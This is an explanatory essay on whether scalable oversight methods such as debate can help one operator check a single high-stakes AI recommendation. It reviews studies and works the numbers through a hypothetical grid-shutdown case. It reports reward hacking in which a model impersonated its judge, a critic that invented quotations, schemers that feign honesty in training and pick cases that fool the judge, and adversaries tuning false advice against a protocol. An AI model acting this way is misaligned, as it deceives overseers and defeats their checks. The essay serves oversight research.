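# Whether scalable oversight techniques can support a single high-stakes human decision

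## One recommendation that the decision maker cannot check

Scalable oversight is a field of AI research that studies how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system. Its methods are mostly used in training, where the supervisor grades or compares the system's answers and the system learns from those verdicts. A person could also use these methods to decide, in a single case, whether to follow a recommendation she could not have worked out herself. This use has had less attention. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the verification to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

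In a hypothetical case, an AI system that monitors an electricity grid advises the operator on a January evening to black out a region of five million people within two hours. It reports an intrusion in the control network and predicts that the intruders will otherwise destroy the large transformers that feed the region, which would take many months to replace. The operator can accept or refuse, but neither she nor anyone she can reach before the deadline can redo the analysis, which rests on patterns across weeks of traffic from thousands of devices.

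She could follow a wrong recommendation (a false acceptance) and cut off heat and light to five million people in winter for nothing, or refuse a right one (a false rejection) and lose the region's transformers. The recommendation could be wrong because the system mistook a faulty sensor for an attack, because the intruders tampered with the system itself to bring about the blackout, or because training left the system with aims that differ from the operator's. Her screen might show the same message in all of these cases, and also when the system is right. In the terms of oversight research, she is the judge, who must decide which answer or recommendation to accept, and the AI system is her adviser.

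### Rules that presuppose a capable judge

A common response to the prospect of powerful AI advice is to require that a human make the decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi called on the two countries to ensure that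 AI stays under human control.

The 2024 text includes no requirement about what the human in control must understand. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University raised a related problem in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He urged both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. Experts in the same US-China dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

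Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, is more demanding. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too heavily. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this standard with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A person's mere presence in the decision process might satisfy a rule of that kind, but effective oversight requires more.

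It is not obvious whether Article 14 would cover the invented grid system. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples accompanying draft guidelines, classes as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, including shutdown procedures. It excludes a system that only monitors the grid's cybersecurity. It also excludes one that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can take precautions, because the warning only adds to her options. The invented system shares features with all three. Even if it is high-risk, the duties for critical infrastructure will apply only from 2 December 2027, because an amending regulation of July 2026 deferred them, as Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* explains. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 normally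 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for shutting down a grid.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The grid operator has the power to refuse, controls her own actions, and wants to protect the region. She lacks epistemic access, which the paper defines as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including knowledge of an action that would reduce the risk. The paper doesn't require perfect knowledge, only enough for her to achieve her purpose, so a technique could give her sufficient knowledge without making her an expert on network intrusions.

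If no technique can help the decision maker check the recommendation, requiring a human decision gives little protection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings, and that poor design can create an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. An operator who presses whichever button the system recommends is close to this position, even though a human has formally made the decision.

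### The techniques and what researchers compare them with

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Proposed solutions generally give the supervisor help, often from AI systems, so that she can answer an easier question than the original one.

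In debate, two advisers of similar ability argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Each adviser has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The grid operator would hear a second system argue, as forcefully as it could, that the supposed intrusion is a sensor fault.

The judge can put the question to several independent advisers and compare their answers. She might give the raw network data to systems from several developers, none of which has seen the original recommendation. Their agreement is informative only to the extent that they do not all fail on the same cases.

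Decomposition splits a question into parts that people or models can judge one at a time, such as whether this command came from outside the company and whether it could reach the transformer controls. Someone then has to combine the answers into a verdict on the shutdown.

A prover-verifier scheme requires a strong system to support its claim with an argument that a weaker checker can test. The checker must be able to tell whether the argument holds, but doesn't need to be able to find it. For the operator, the system might have to point to specific records that she can compare with a trusted copy.

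Researchers need a baseline to tell whether such techniques help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced one called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. The answer is assigned at random, so the adviser argues for the correct one half the time. They meant it as a worst case for training on human feedback, which rewards a model for sounding right if judges cannot tell true answers from false ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also examined open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose, as an ordinary AI assistant does.

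Open consultancy is the closer match for the operator, who faces one system that forms its own recommendation. A serviceable monitoring system would presumably be right far more than half the time, so a judge who simply believed it would usually do well. But almost any help looks valuable when compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, which is why Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline.

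Experimenters also need a way to know whether a judge decided well when the judge does not know it herself. The usual answer is sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed. Non-experts work with a model that is more capable than they are at some task but less capable than experts. They may not consult the experts, who only score the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this further by using multiple-choice questions with an answer key in place of the experts. During the task, the participants resemble the grid operator because they have a capable adviser of doubtful reliability and no easy way to be certain that a decision is correct. The long-run aim is to find techniques that work on the first attempt and without expert feedback, which is close to what the operator needs. But the experimenters can check the answers against the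 key afterwards and count the mistakes.

### What makes a decision one-off and high-stakes

The operator's decision is difficult in several ways that people often treat as one. Nobody can undo it. No similar case will follow for her to learn from. It may never become clear whether the recommendation was correct, and she has very little time to decide.

Both of her options could do irreversible harm. If she cuts the power, people could die of cold before engineers restore it the next morning, and if she refuses, the transformers could burn. She also lacks the feedback that many experiments provide. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after each debate so that the judges could adjust their strategy, but they note that such feedback will not necessarily be available when someone deploys a debate system. An operator who receives one such warning in her career has no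 past warnings to help her decide how much to trust it.

Whether she ever learns the truth depends partly on what she chooses. If she refuses and the transformers fail as the system predicted, she knows that the recommendation was right. If she refuses and nothing happens, it was probably wrong, although the intruders may have held back for their own reasons. If she accepts, the transformers survive whether or not an attack was coming. Investigators may later find malicious code in the network, but whether it would have destroyed the transformers that night could remain in dispute for years. Accepting a wrong recommendation can therefore look like a success, and both the operator and the system's developer would have some interest in seeing it that way.

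The deadline limits how much oversight she can use. Two hours may be enough to read a debate or test a few selected records, but it is unlikely to be enough to commission a fresh analysis from people who have never seen the network.

These features do not always occur together. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans, where clinicians must decide quickly and a missed bleed may do permanent harm. But a hospital sees many such scans, and a senior radiologist can audit the decisions and have the tool corrected. A government choosing a permanent burial site for nuclear waste can take years and consult whomever it likes, but it may make the choice only once, and nobody alive will see the final result. An oversight technique that needs many rounds of argument could work for the waste site but be too slow for the hospital. The hospital could instead use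 a technique that needs a long record of past cases, which the government does not have. The grid operator has neither the time for many rounds of argument nor a long record of past cases. Her decision is also far from the low-stakes setting for which much of the theory was developed, where no small number of decisions matters much.

### When a technique beats deference

A technique is useful if it lowers false acceptance without raising false rejection so much that the judge would do better by deferring. Both errors matter because either is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a judge who rejects every recommendation never accepts a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a maximum chance that a review accepts a false claim and a minimum chance that it accepts a true claim from an honest system.

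Deference provides a baseline that one can write down. Suppose that a share *p* of an adviser's recommendations is right. A judge who always accepts is then right with probability *p*. Now give her a technique, and let *a* be the rate at which she still accepts wrong recommendations and *r* the rate at which she refuses right ones. Her accuracy becomes *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), which is higher than *p* only if

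(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) > *p* × *r*

To do better than deferring to the adviser, the decision maker must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This is hard when the adviser is good. If an adviser is right in 90 of 100 comparable cases, always deferring produces ten errors. A technique that exposes half of the wrong recommendations prevents five of those errors, but if it also leads the decision maker to reject five of the 90 right ones, or about 5.6 per cent, there is no net gain. Techniques that catch more wrong recommendations also tend to cause more right ones to be rejected. With language models as judges, Kenton and colleagues found that open debate let fewer wrong choices through than open consultancy did, but was less accurate when the adviser had chosen correctly.

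This count treats the two errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If losing the transformers did ten times as much harm as a needless blackout, the same technique would be worth using only if it made the operator refuse fewer than one in 180 correct recommendations. If a needless blackout were instead ten times worse than losing the transformers, always refusing would do less expected harm than always deferring, even with this fairly reliable adviser, and a technique would have to do better than always refusing to be worth using.

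## Why a method that works in training may not settle a single case

A technique such as debate could help the grid operator in three ways. The developer could have used debates to train the monitoring system to give honest advice, so that the operator can take its word. She could instead hold a debate that evening between systems with no training in debate. Or she could hold one between systems that had learned from earlier debates. Each way depends on different conditions, so evidence that one works may not be evidence that the others do.

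### Training an adviser, debating the case live, or doing both

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, which learn from winning and losing before a human judge. After training, a user can stop as soon as the systems have stated their answers. According to the paper, the systems could still simulate debates at that stage to strengthen an answer, but the user doesn't need to see them. Under the original proposal, the operator would therefore read a recommendation without seeing a debate.

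This requires no skill in judging arguments and takes none of her two hours. But it works only if training made the system honest and that honesty carries over to an emergency unlike anything in the training data, and she cannot check either condition.

A live debate has different requirements, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to identify them in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They ran debates without any training on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected correct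 ones about as often.

In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution less often after the critic objected, treating the objection as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a live critic helps if it can classify answers better than the judge and the judge verifies its claims. This is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule, because there were only five pairings and all the judges were models. It is also discouraging for the operator, who would have to verify claims about weeks of network traffic, whereas the model judges could see the whole problem and the whole solution.

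Doing both requires everything that the other two require. There is some evidence that training improves live debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open-source model to debate before a judge of roughly GPT-4's ability. The trained debater won 67 per cent of its debates against the average debater in their sample, and the judge became more accurate. However, explicit refutation, which the case for debate depends on, did not yet seem to influence the judge's decisions. Training also made a lone consultant more persuasive, and it convinced the judge of its position 52 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent.

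### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, Paul Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, described the low-stakes setting, where a good training signal would be enough because no small number of decisions matters much. An AI system may behave badly when it meets something new, but its developer can collect the new cases and retrain it before much harm has accumulated, so nobody has to foresee every difficult case.

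Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate his formal version. Given a perfect training objective, a system that keeps learning while in use can achieve a total utility within

O(*ρk*√*T*)

of what a fully aligned system would achieve. Here *ρ* is the largest difference in utility that any single decision can make. The delay before retraining is *k*, counted in decisions, and *T* is the number of decisions overall. The *O* means that the result holds up to some constant factor.

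Suppose this constant is one and the developer retrains after every decision, so *k* is also one. Over 10,000 decisions, the system could fall short of an aligned system by at most 100*ρ*, or a hundredth of *ρ* per decision on average. Over a million decisions, the average shortfall is at most a thousandth of *ρ*. The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions because the system learns from its mistakes.

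With one decision, *T* is 1 and the bound becomes *ρk*. But *ρ* is already the largest loss one decision can cause, and *k* is at least one, so the bound doesn't rule out the worst possible outcome. It would hold even for an adviser that was trying to bring that outcome about. This hardly matters if *ρ* is small, as when the system only chooses which of two minor alarms an engineer should look at first. But if *ρ* is the loss of a region's transformers, the bound gives the operator no reassurance.

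Counting the thousands of routine decisions the monitoring system makes each year makes *T* large but doesn't help, because *ρ* has to cover the most damaging decision in the series. Once the series includes an emergency shutdown, 10,000 decisions give a bound of 100 shutdown-sized losses, which is far more than the region could suffer. Retraining the system also would not replace the lost transformers.

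The formula also assumes a perfect objective, which no developer has. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of the form O(*ρk*√*T* + *ρε′T*) for an objective that leaves the system wrong in a fraction *ε′* of cases. The new term comes to *ρε′* per decision, however many decisions there are. This is the harm of a mistake multiplied by how often mistakes happen. An operator could use that product for her own decision only if she had reason to think that an error rate measured over many cases applied to hers.

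### A safety case that excludes high-stakes decisions

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

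The argument has four steps. First, training has taught the agent to debate well. Second, an agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers. Third, the agent's answers stay mostly correct in use because the developers keep training it. Fourth, the few remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because successful sabotage would take many bad actions and the agent cannot take that many without the debates exposing it.

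Buhl and colleagues limit this argument to low-stakes settings and explain which steps fail elsewhere. If a single bad action can cause disaster, the last step is false by definition. The step about continued training also fails because a developer cannot rely on correcting the system after its mistakes. An agent that had only pretended to be honest during training could then act differently when it mattered. Buhl and colleagues expect that the low-stakes condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and they consider the argument weak with current techniques even where it does hold.

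They have some ideas for extending it, though they say they are far from confident in them. A developer could apply debate to many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, which resembles what the operator would do with a live debate. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer errors where an error would be more severe, so that the ones that slip through are mostly harmless. That might be true of honest mistakes, but someone who wanted to cause a blackout would look for the severe errors that judges miss.

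### What debate training has achieved

The best evidence that debate improves training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the proposed solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

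In the baseline, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. About 30 per cent of the way through training, it was doing this roughly 90 per cent of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a critic present, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

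Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 per cent for the baseline. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that model. The researchers put more weight on the stability than on the two extra points. A developer who lacks correct answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

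These percentages measure the solutions the trained model writes before any critic responds. They therefore support trusting a trained adviser's answer, but they don't show whether a person who watched a debate would decide better. They are also averages over problems drawn at random from the same collection as the training problems. The experiment did not test whether the benefit carries over to a different kind of problem, as the operator would need it to.

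The critic's behaviour suggests that debaters useful in training may be poor live advisers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It invented quotations when the judge was weakened. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words or fewer. A developer can accept this behaviour if the solutions improve, because the critic has no role after training. An operator who kept it as a live adviser would hear an objection to nearly every recommendation, right or wrong, and could learn little from the fact that it objected.

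A less encouraging result concerns the form of debate proposed in the safety case, in which one system breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on this form of debate and found that the models either learned to exploit the estimating system's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can find. But they started from a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the failure is weak evidence about the systems that would advise a grid operator.

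### Random errors and systematic errors

If a judge grading answers during training gets 16 in every 100 wrong at random, a correct answer earns a reward 84% of the time and a wrong answer 16%. Over thousands of gradings, the model still learns that correct answers are rewarded more often, though it learns this more slowly than it would without the errors. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out in this way, but worry about systematic ones, such as favoring claims that appeal to human biases or emotions.

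Now suppose the judge makes just as many mistakes but always on the same kind of answer, say wrong answers written in an authoritative tone. These answers earn a reward every time, so the model learns to write more of them. The judge's error rate then climbs above 16 per cent because the judge sees more of the answers it gets wrong. Something like this happened in the DeepMind baseline.

Both random and systematic errors matter for a single decision. If the judge errs at random, the operator has a 16 per cent chance of a wrong verdict, with no later verdicts to make up for it. If the judge errs systematically and her case is of the kind that fools it, the verdict is certain to be wrong. She cannot tell these situations apart unless she knows which kinds of case fool the judge, because the overall error rate is 16 per cent in both.

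A trainer can also reject doubtful answers more safely than the operator can. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A withheld reward matters little when thousands more will follow, but if the operator rejects a right recommendation, the intruders destroy the transformers.

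### What one verdict is worth

To see how much a single verdict should change the operator's mind, suppose that before any check she has good grounds to be 95 per cent confident in the recommendation. She then runs a protocol that gives the correct verdict on 84 per cent of right recommendations and 84 per cent of wrong ones, matching the overall accuracy of the human judges who used debate in the study by Michael and colleagues. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 recommendations like hers.

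| | Protocol accepts | Protocol rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right recommendations | 798 | 152 |
| 50 wrong recommendations | 8 | 42 |
| Odds that the recommendation is right | about 100 to 1 | about 3.6 to 1 |

Bayes' rule gives the same odds. Her starting odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The protocol is 84/16 = 5.25 times as likely to accept a right recommendation as a wrong one, a ratio called the likelihood ratio. An acceptance multiplies her odds by 5.25, to about 100 to 1, and a rejection divides them by 5.25, to about 3.6 to 1.

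So a recommendation that the protocol rejects still has a 78 per cent chance of being right. An operator who obeyed every verdict would be right in 840 cases out of 1,000, whereas one who always followed the system's recommendation would be right in 950.

The protocol can still be useful, because a needless shutdown and a missed one may do different amounts of harm. The operator should cut the power if the odds that the recommendation is right exceed the harm of a needless shutdown divided by the harm of a missed one. Without the protocol, she should cut the power if this ratio is below 19. The threshold rises to 100 after an acceptance and falls to 3.6 after a rejection. The protocol can therefore change her choice only if a needless shutdown is between 3.6 and 100 times as bad as a missed one. Whatever the protocol's result, she should cut the power if the ratio is below that range and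 leave it on if the ratio is above it.

Within the range, the protocol can be valuable. If a missed shutdown does one unit of harm and a needless one does ten, then always deferring over 1,000 cases does 500 units of harm, from 50 needless shutdowns. Following the protocol does 80 units of harm from eight needless shutdowns and 152 from missed ones, for a total of 232, less than half as much.

The grid case probably lies outside the range. Many months without transformers would be worse for most people than one night without power, so the ratio is below one. Even if the two harms were equal, a rejection would justify refusing only if it divided the odds that the adviser is right by more than 19. A protocol that judges right and wrong recommendations equally well would have to be more than 95 per cent accurate to do that, and so more reliable than the adviser. If a missed shutdown were ten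 times as bad as a needless one, the protocol would have to be about 99.5 per cent accurate.

The protocol's verdict matters more when the operator has less trust in the adviser. If she began with only 60 per cent confidence in the recommendation, her odds of 1.5 to 1 would rise to about 7.9 to 1 after an acceptance and fall to about 0.29 to 1 after a rejection. The verdict would then determine her decision even if both possible mistakes were equally harmful. Her real confidence may be closer to this level, because the system has never recommended a shutdown before, and a good record on routine alarms is a poor basis for 95 per cent confidence in its first extraordinary one.

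### An adversary can choose the case

All these figures assume that the protocol errs on the operator's case as often as it does on average. That is a fair starting point if the alarm came from a faulty sensor and the protocol has been tried on similar faults, but a poor one if somebody wants the protocol to fail.

Intruders who took over the monitoring system would need only one false recommendation to succeed, and they could choose its timing and supporting evidence. If they obtained a copy of the protocol, they could test false recommendations against it and send only one that passed. A system with aims of its own could do much the same without any intruder, by giving sound advice on routine matters and false advice only where it expected to fool the judge. Buhl and colleagues treat this kind of scheming as the main danger in the final step of their argument. They assume that every remaining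 error has the worst possible consequences, because they cannot tell where the judges will fail.

Suppose the protocol still accepts 84 per cent of right recommendations but now accepts 80 per cent of wrong ones, because an adversary selected them. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance drops from 5.25 to 1.05. The operator's odds rise from 19 to about 20, but she believes they have risen to 100. The 84 per cent accuracy would still be a correct report of the experiments, and she would see nothing on her screen to show that it no longer applied.

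### More effort than any training label could receive

A single decision also has an advantage over training, because far more effort can go into it. A training run needs an enormous number of verdicts, so each must take little time and computation. At DeepMind, a small model read each exchange eight times and the critic was limited to 150 words. A decision about whether to black out a region can justify days of work, human experts as judges, critiques as long as the subject requires, and many repetitions.

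A single high-stakes decision can justify spending much more per question than training can. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. Labelling 100,000 training problems at that price would cost $50 million, whereas $500 is negligible for one decision that affects five million people.

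Repeating a protocol can add a great deal of accuracy if the runs err independently. Two independent rejections from the 84 per cent protocol would each divide the operator's odds by 5.25, taking them from 19 to about 0.7. She would then have reason to refuse even if both kinds of error were equally harmful, whereas a single rejection would not be enough. Three acceptances in a row would raise her odds to more than 2,700 to 1. But repeated runs share the blind spots of their models and judges, so an adversary who has found a blind spot will get through every run.

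How the operator combines the verdicts also matters. Buhl and colleagues propose to debate each finished research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. With three independent runs of the 84 per cent protocol, a wrong recommendation would pass all three about four times in 1,000, but a right one would fail at least once 41 per cent of the time. The AI company loses little when it discards a sound paper, since the agent can write another. The operator, however, would refuse two in five justified shutdowns, so she would do better to weigh the verdicts together than to require unanimity.

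More effort can do harm if it goes into making the recommendation convincing. On ten programming problems, Arcadia Alignment compared a randomly chosen solution with the one a weak judge rated highest out of as many as 20. Choosing the highest-rated solution raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect. An operator who keeps sending an explanation back until it persuades her would be making the same kind of selection, with herself as the judge. She would do better to spend the time on fresh criticism of the first version.

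The deadline determines how much of this is possible. A government choosing a burial site for nuclear waste could pay for years of critiques and hire people to search for the protocol's blind spots before relying on it. The grid operator has two hours. With enough computers, she could run hundreds of debates at once, but people would have to read them, and she might find only a dozen colleagues with time to read one each.

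## How debate works and what its guarantees assume

In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, both debaters see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss. The proposal was for training, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems, which is how the grid operator would use it.

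### One debate about the shutdown

Suppose the operator asks both the monitoring system and a second system, the challenger, whether to black out the region. The monitoring system answers yes and the challenger answers no.

Each debater has to commit to its answer before it argues. Irving and colleagues tested this rule with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4 per cent when the liar could adapt its answer during the debate.

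The monitoring system opens by reporting abnormal readings from four substations, which it attributes to intruders testing the transformer controls. The challenger blames a faulty power supply, which it says all four sensors share. The monitoring system replies that the fourth sensor has its own supply, and quotes the installation record. The challenger says that engineers moved that sensor to the shared supply last month and never updated the record. The operator calls the substation, where an engineer opens a cabinet and finds that the fourth sensor does have its own supply. The challenger has no reply, so the operator decides in favor of the monitoring system.

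Debaters can help the judge by quoting from data she could never read in full, but only if they cannot fake the quotations. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed. If the intruders had altered the installation record, both debaters might quote it in good faith and be wrong. The engineer's look inside the cabinet is better evidence because nobody can change the wiring through the network.

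The original game has no step for questions, though the operator would surely want to ask some. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters in their experiments with people made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. The paper's remedy is cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the argument since then, so it cannot tailor its answer to it.

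The operator also shouldn't stop the debate as soon as she feels sure, because after the challenger's first reply she might have felt sure that the power supply was to blame. The debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind.

### How a large dispute becomes a small one

The wiring of one sensor decides the debate because the challenger chose to dispute it, even though the wiring does not itself show that a region should lose power. Under the rules, a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points and loses if it switches to another line of argument, so the challenger should attack the weakest part of the case. If its best attack fails, the rest of the case is probably sound.

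*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software, in which a dispute over a long piece of code narrows to one function, then to one step, and finally to which version of a library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the code.

Debate can narrow some disputes mechanically. Suppose the monitoring system reports that intruders have altered the software on 300 of the grid's 4,096 control devices, and the challenger disputes this, giving a lower number. The monitoring system must then give a count for each half of the devices. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the challenger identifies which. The monitoring system splits that half in two, and the process repeats until, after 12 rounds, one device remains for an engineer to inspect. Irving and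 colleagues use the same procedure for counting prime numbers. The procedure relies on the counts adding up exactly, and it assumes that the challenger can identify at every round which half contains the error.

### Why honesty should win

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, often with further lies, while the opponent only has to disprove one part. Whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question, as they say, but they support it with an analogy from the theory of computation.

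Computer scientists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The judge can be modelled as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. The problems it can solve alone form the class P. If one adviser may show it a proposed solution, it can also handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Finding a timetable without clashes is one such problem, since anyone can check a finished timetable.

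A second adviser allows the judge to settle claims of a different form:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater can make a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever reply *y* the second debater gives. The judge could not try every reply herself, but she doesn't need to, because the second debater has every reason to find the best one. More rounds add more layers of "there is" and "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it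 is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

The claim "this command came from outside the company" is like a problem in NP, because one adviser could show the operator the record that proves it. "No innocent explanation fits the data" is harder to establish, because it covers every possible explanation and no single record could prove it. The operator can test that claim by having a challenger offer the best innocent explanation it can find.

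### How much the judge has to check

The original result assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. A debate might therefore favour honesty in theory but require the honest debater to search through more possibilities than any computer could. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this assumption for some problems. In its protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

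In the simplest version, the first debater writes out its whole argument step by step, the second points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. A single adviser answering random questions can also settle any problem in PSPACE, but the paper explains that this result fails once the calculation has to consult human judgement, so it uses two competing debaters.

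People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the paper also treats the judge's answers as partly random. Under the weaker guarantee that results, the protocol accepts a true claim at least 60 per cent of the time and a false one at most 40 per cent of the time. Acceptance is therefore guaranteed only to be at least 1.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, which would move the operator's odds from 19:1 to 28.5:1. Taking a majority vote over about 130 independent runs would raise the guarantee to 99 per cent.

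A constant number of judgements can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers, even when the conclusion is not very sensitive to those answers. The constants were presumably chosen for the proof rather than for practical use, and a better analysis might reduce them greatly, but the operator has perhaps a dozen colleagues to ask. In any case, the paper proposes using human judges only during training. After that, the two models still debate each new question, but the user trusts the answer unless the second model objects.

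In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how many bits (single yes-or-no symbols) of a debate transcript the judge must read. They show that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. For an input of a million bits, they put it at around 20.

The judge needs to read only 23 bits to check a calculation with a million steps, and most of those bits give the location of a single step. The first debater writes down the result of every elementary step, and the second writes down the location of a step that it says is wrong. Picking out one step among a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those and then three more, for the step's result and its two inputs. A calculation with a trillion steps would take 43 bits in all.

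This saves a lot of reading time, but the verdict then depends entirely on one step. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who checks that step without error. The paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models behave this way.

### What perfect play says about one transcript

These theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that the debater the operator is using follows it. If the challenger played perfectly and lost, the monitoring system was right. If it played well but imperfectly, its loss is only evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often such a challenger misses a flaw. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The winner is probably the better player, but that inference would be much less safe if both players were beginners.

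A challenger's small chance of error in each round adds up over a debate. Suppose the monitoring system has lied about the number of altered devices, and the challenger has a 2 per cent chance of picking the wrong half in each round. The chance that it picks correctly in all 12 rounds is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent. In the other 22 per cent of debates, the search ends at a device that the monitoring system described truthfully. The operator sees a challenge, an inspection and a claim that held up, just as she would if the system had been honest.

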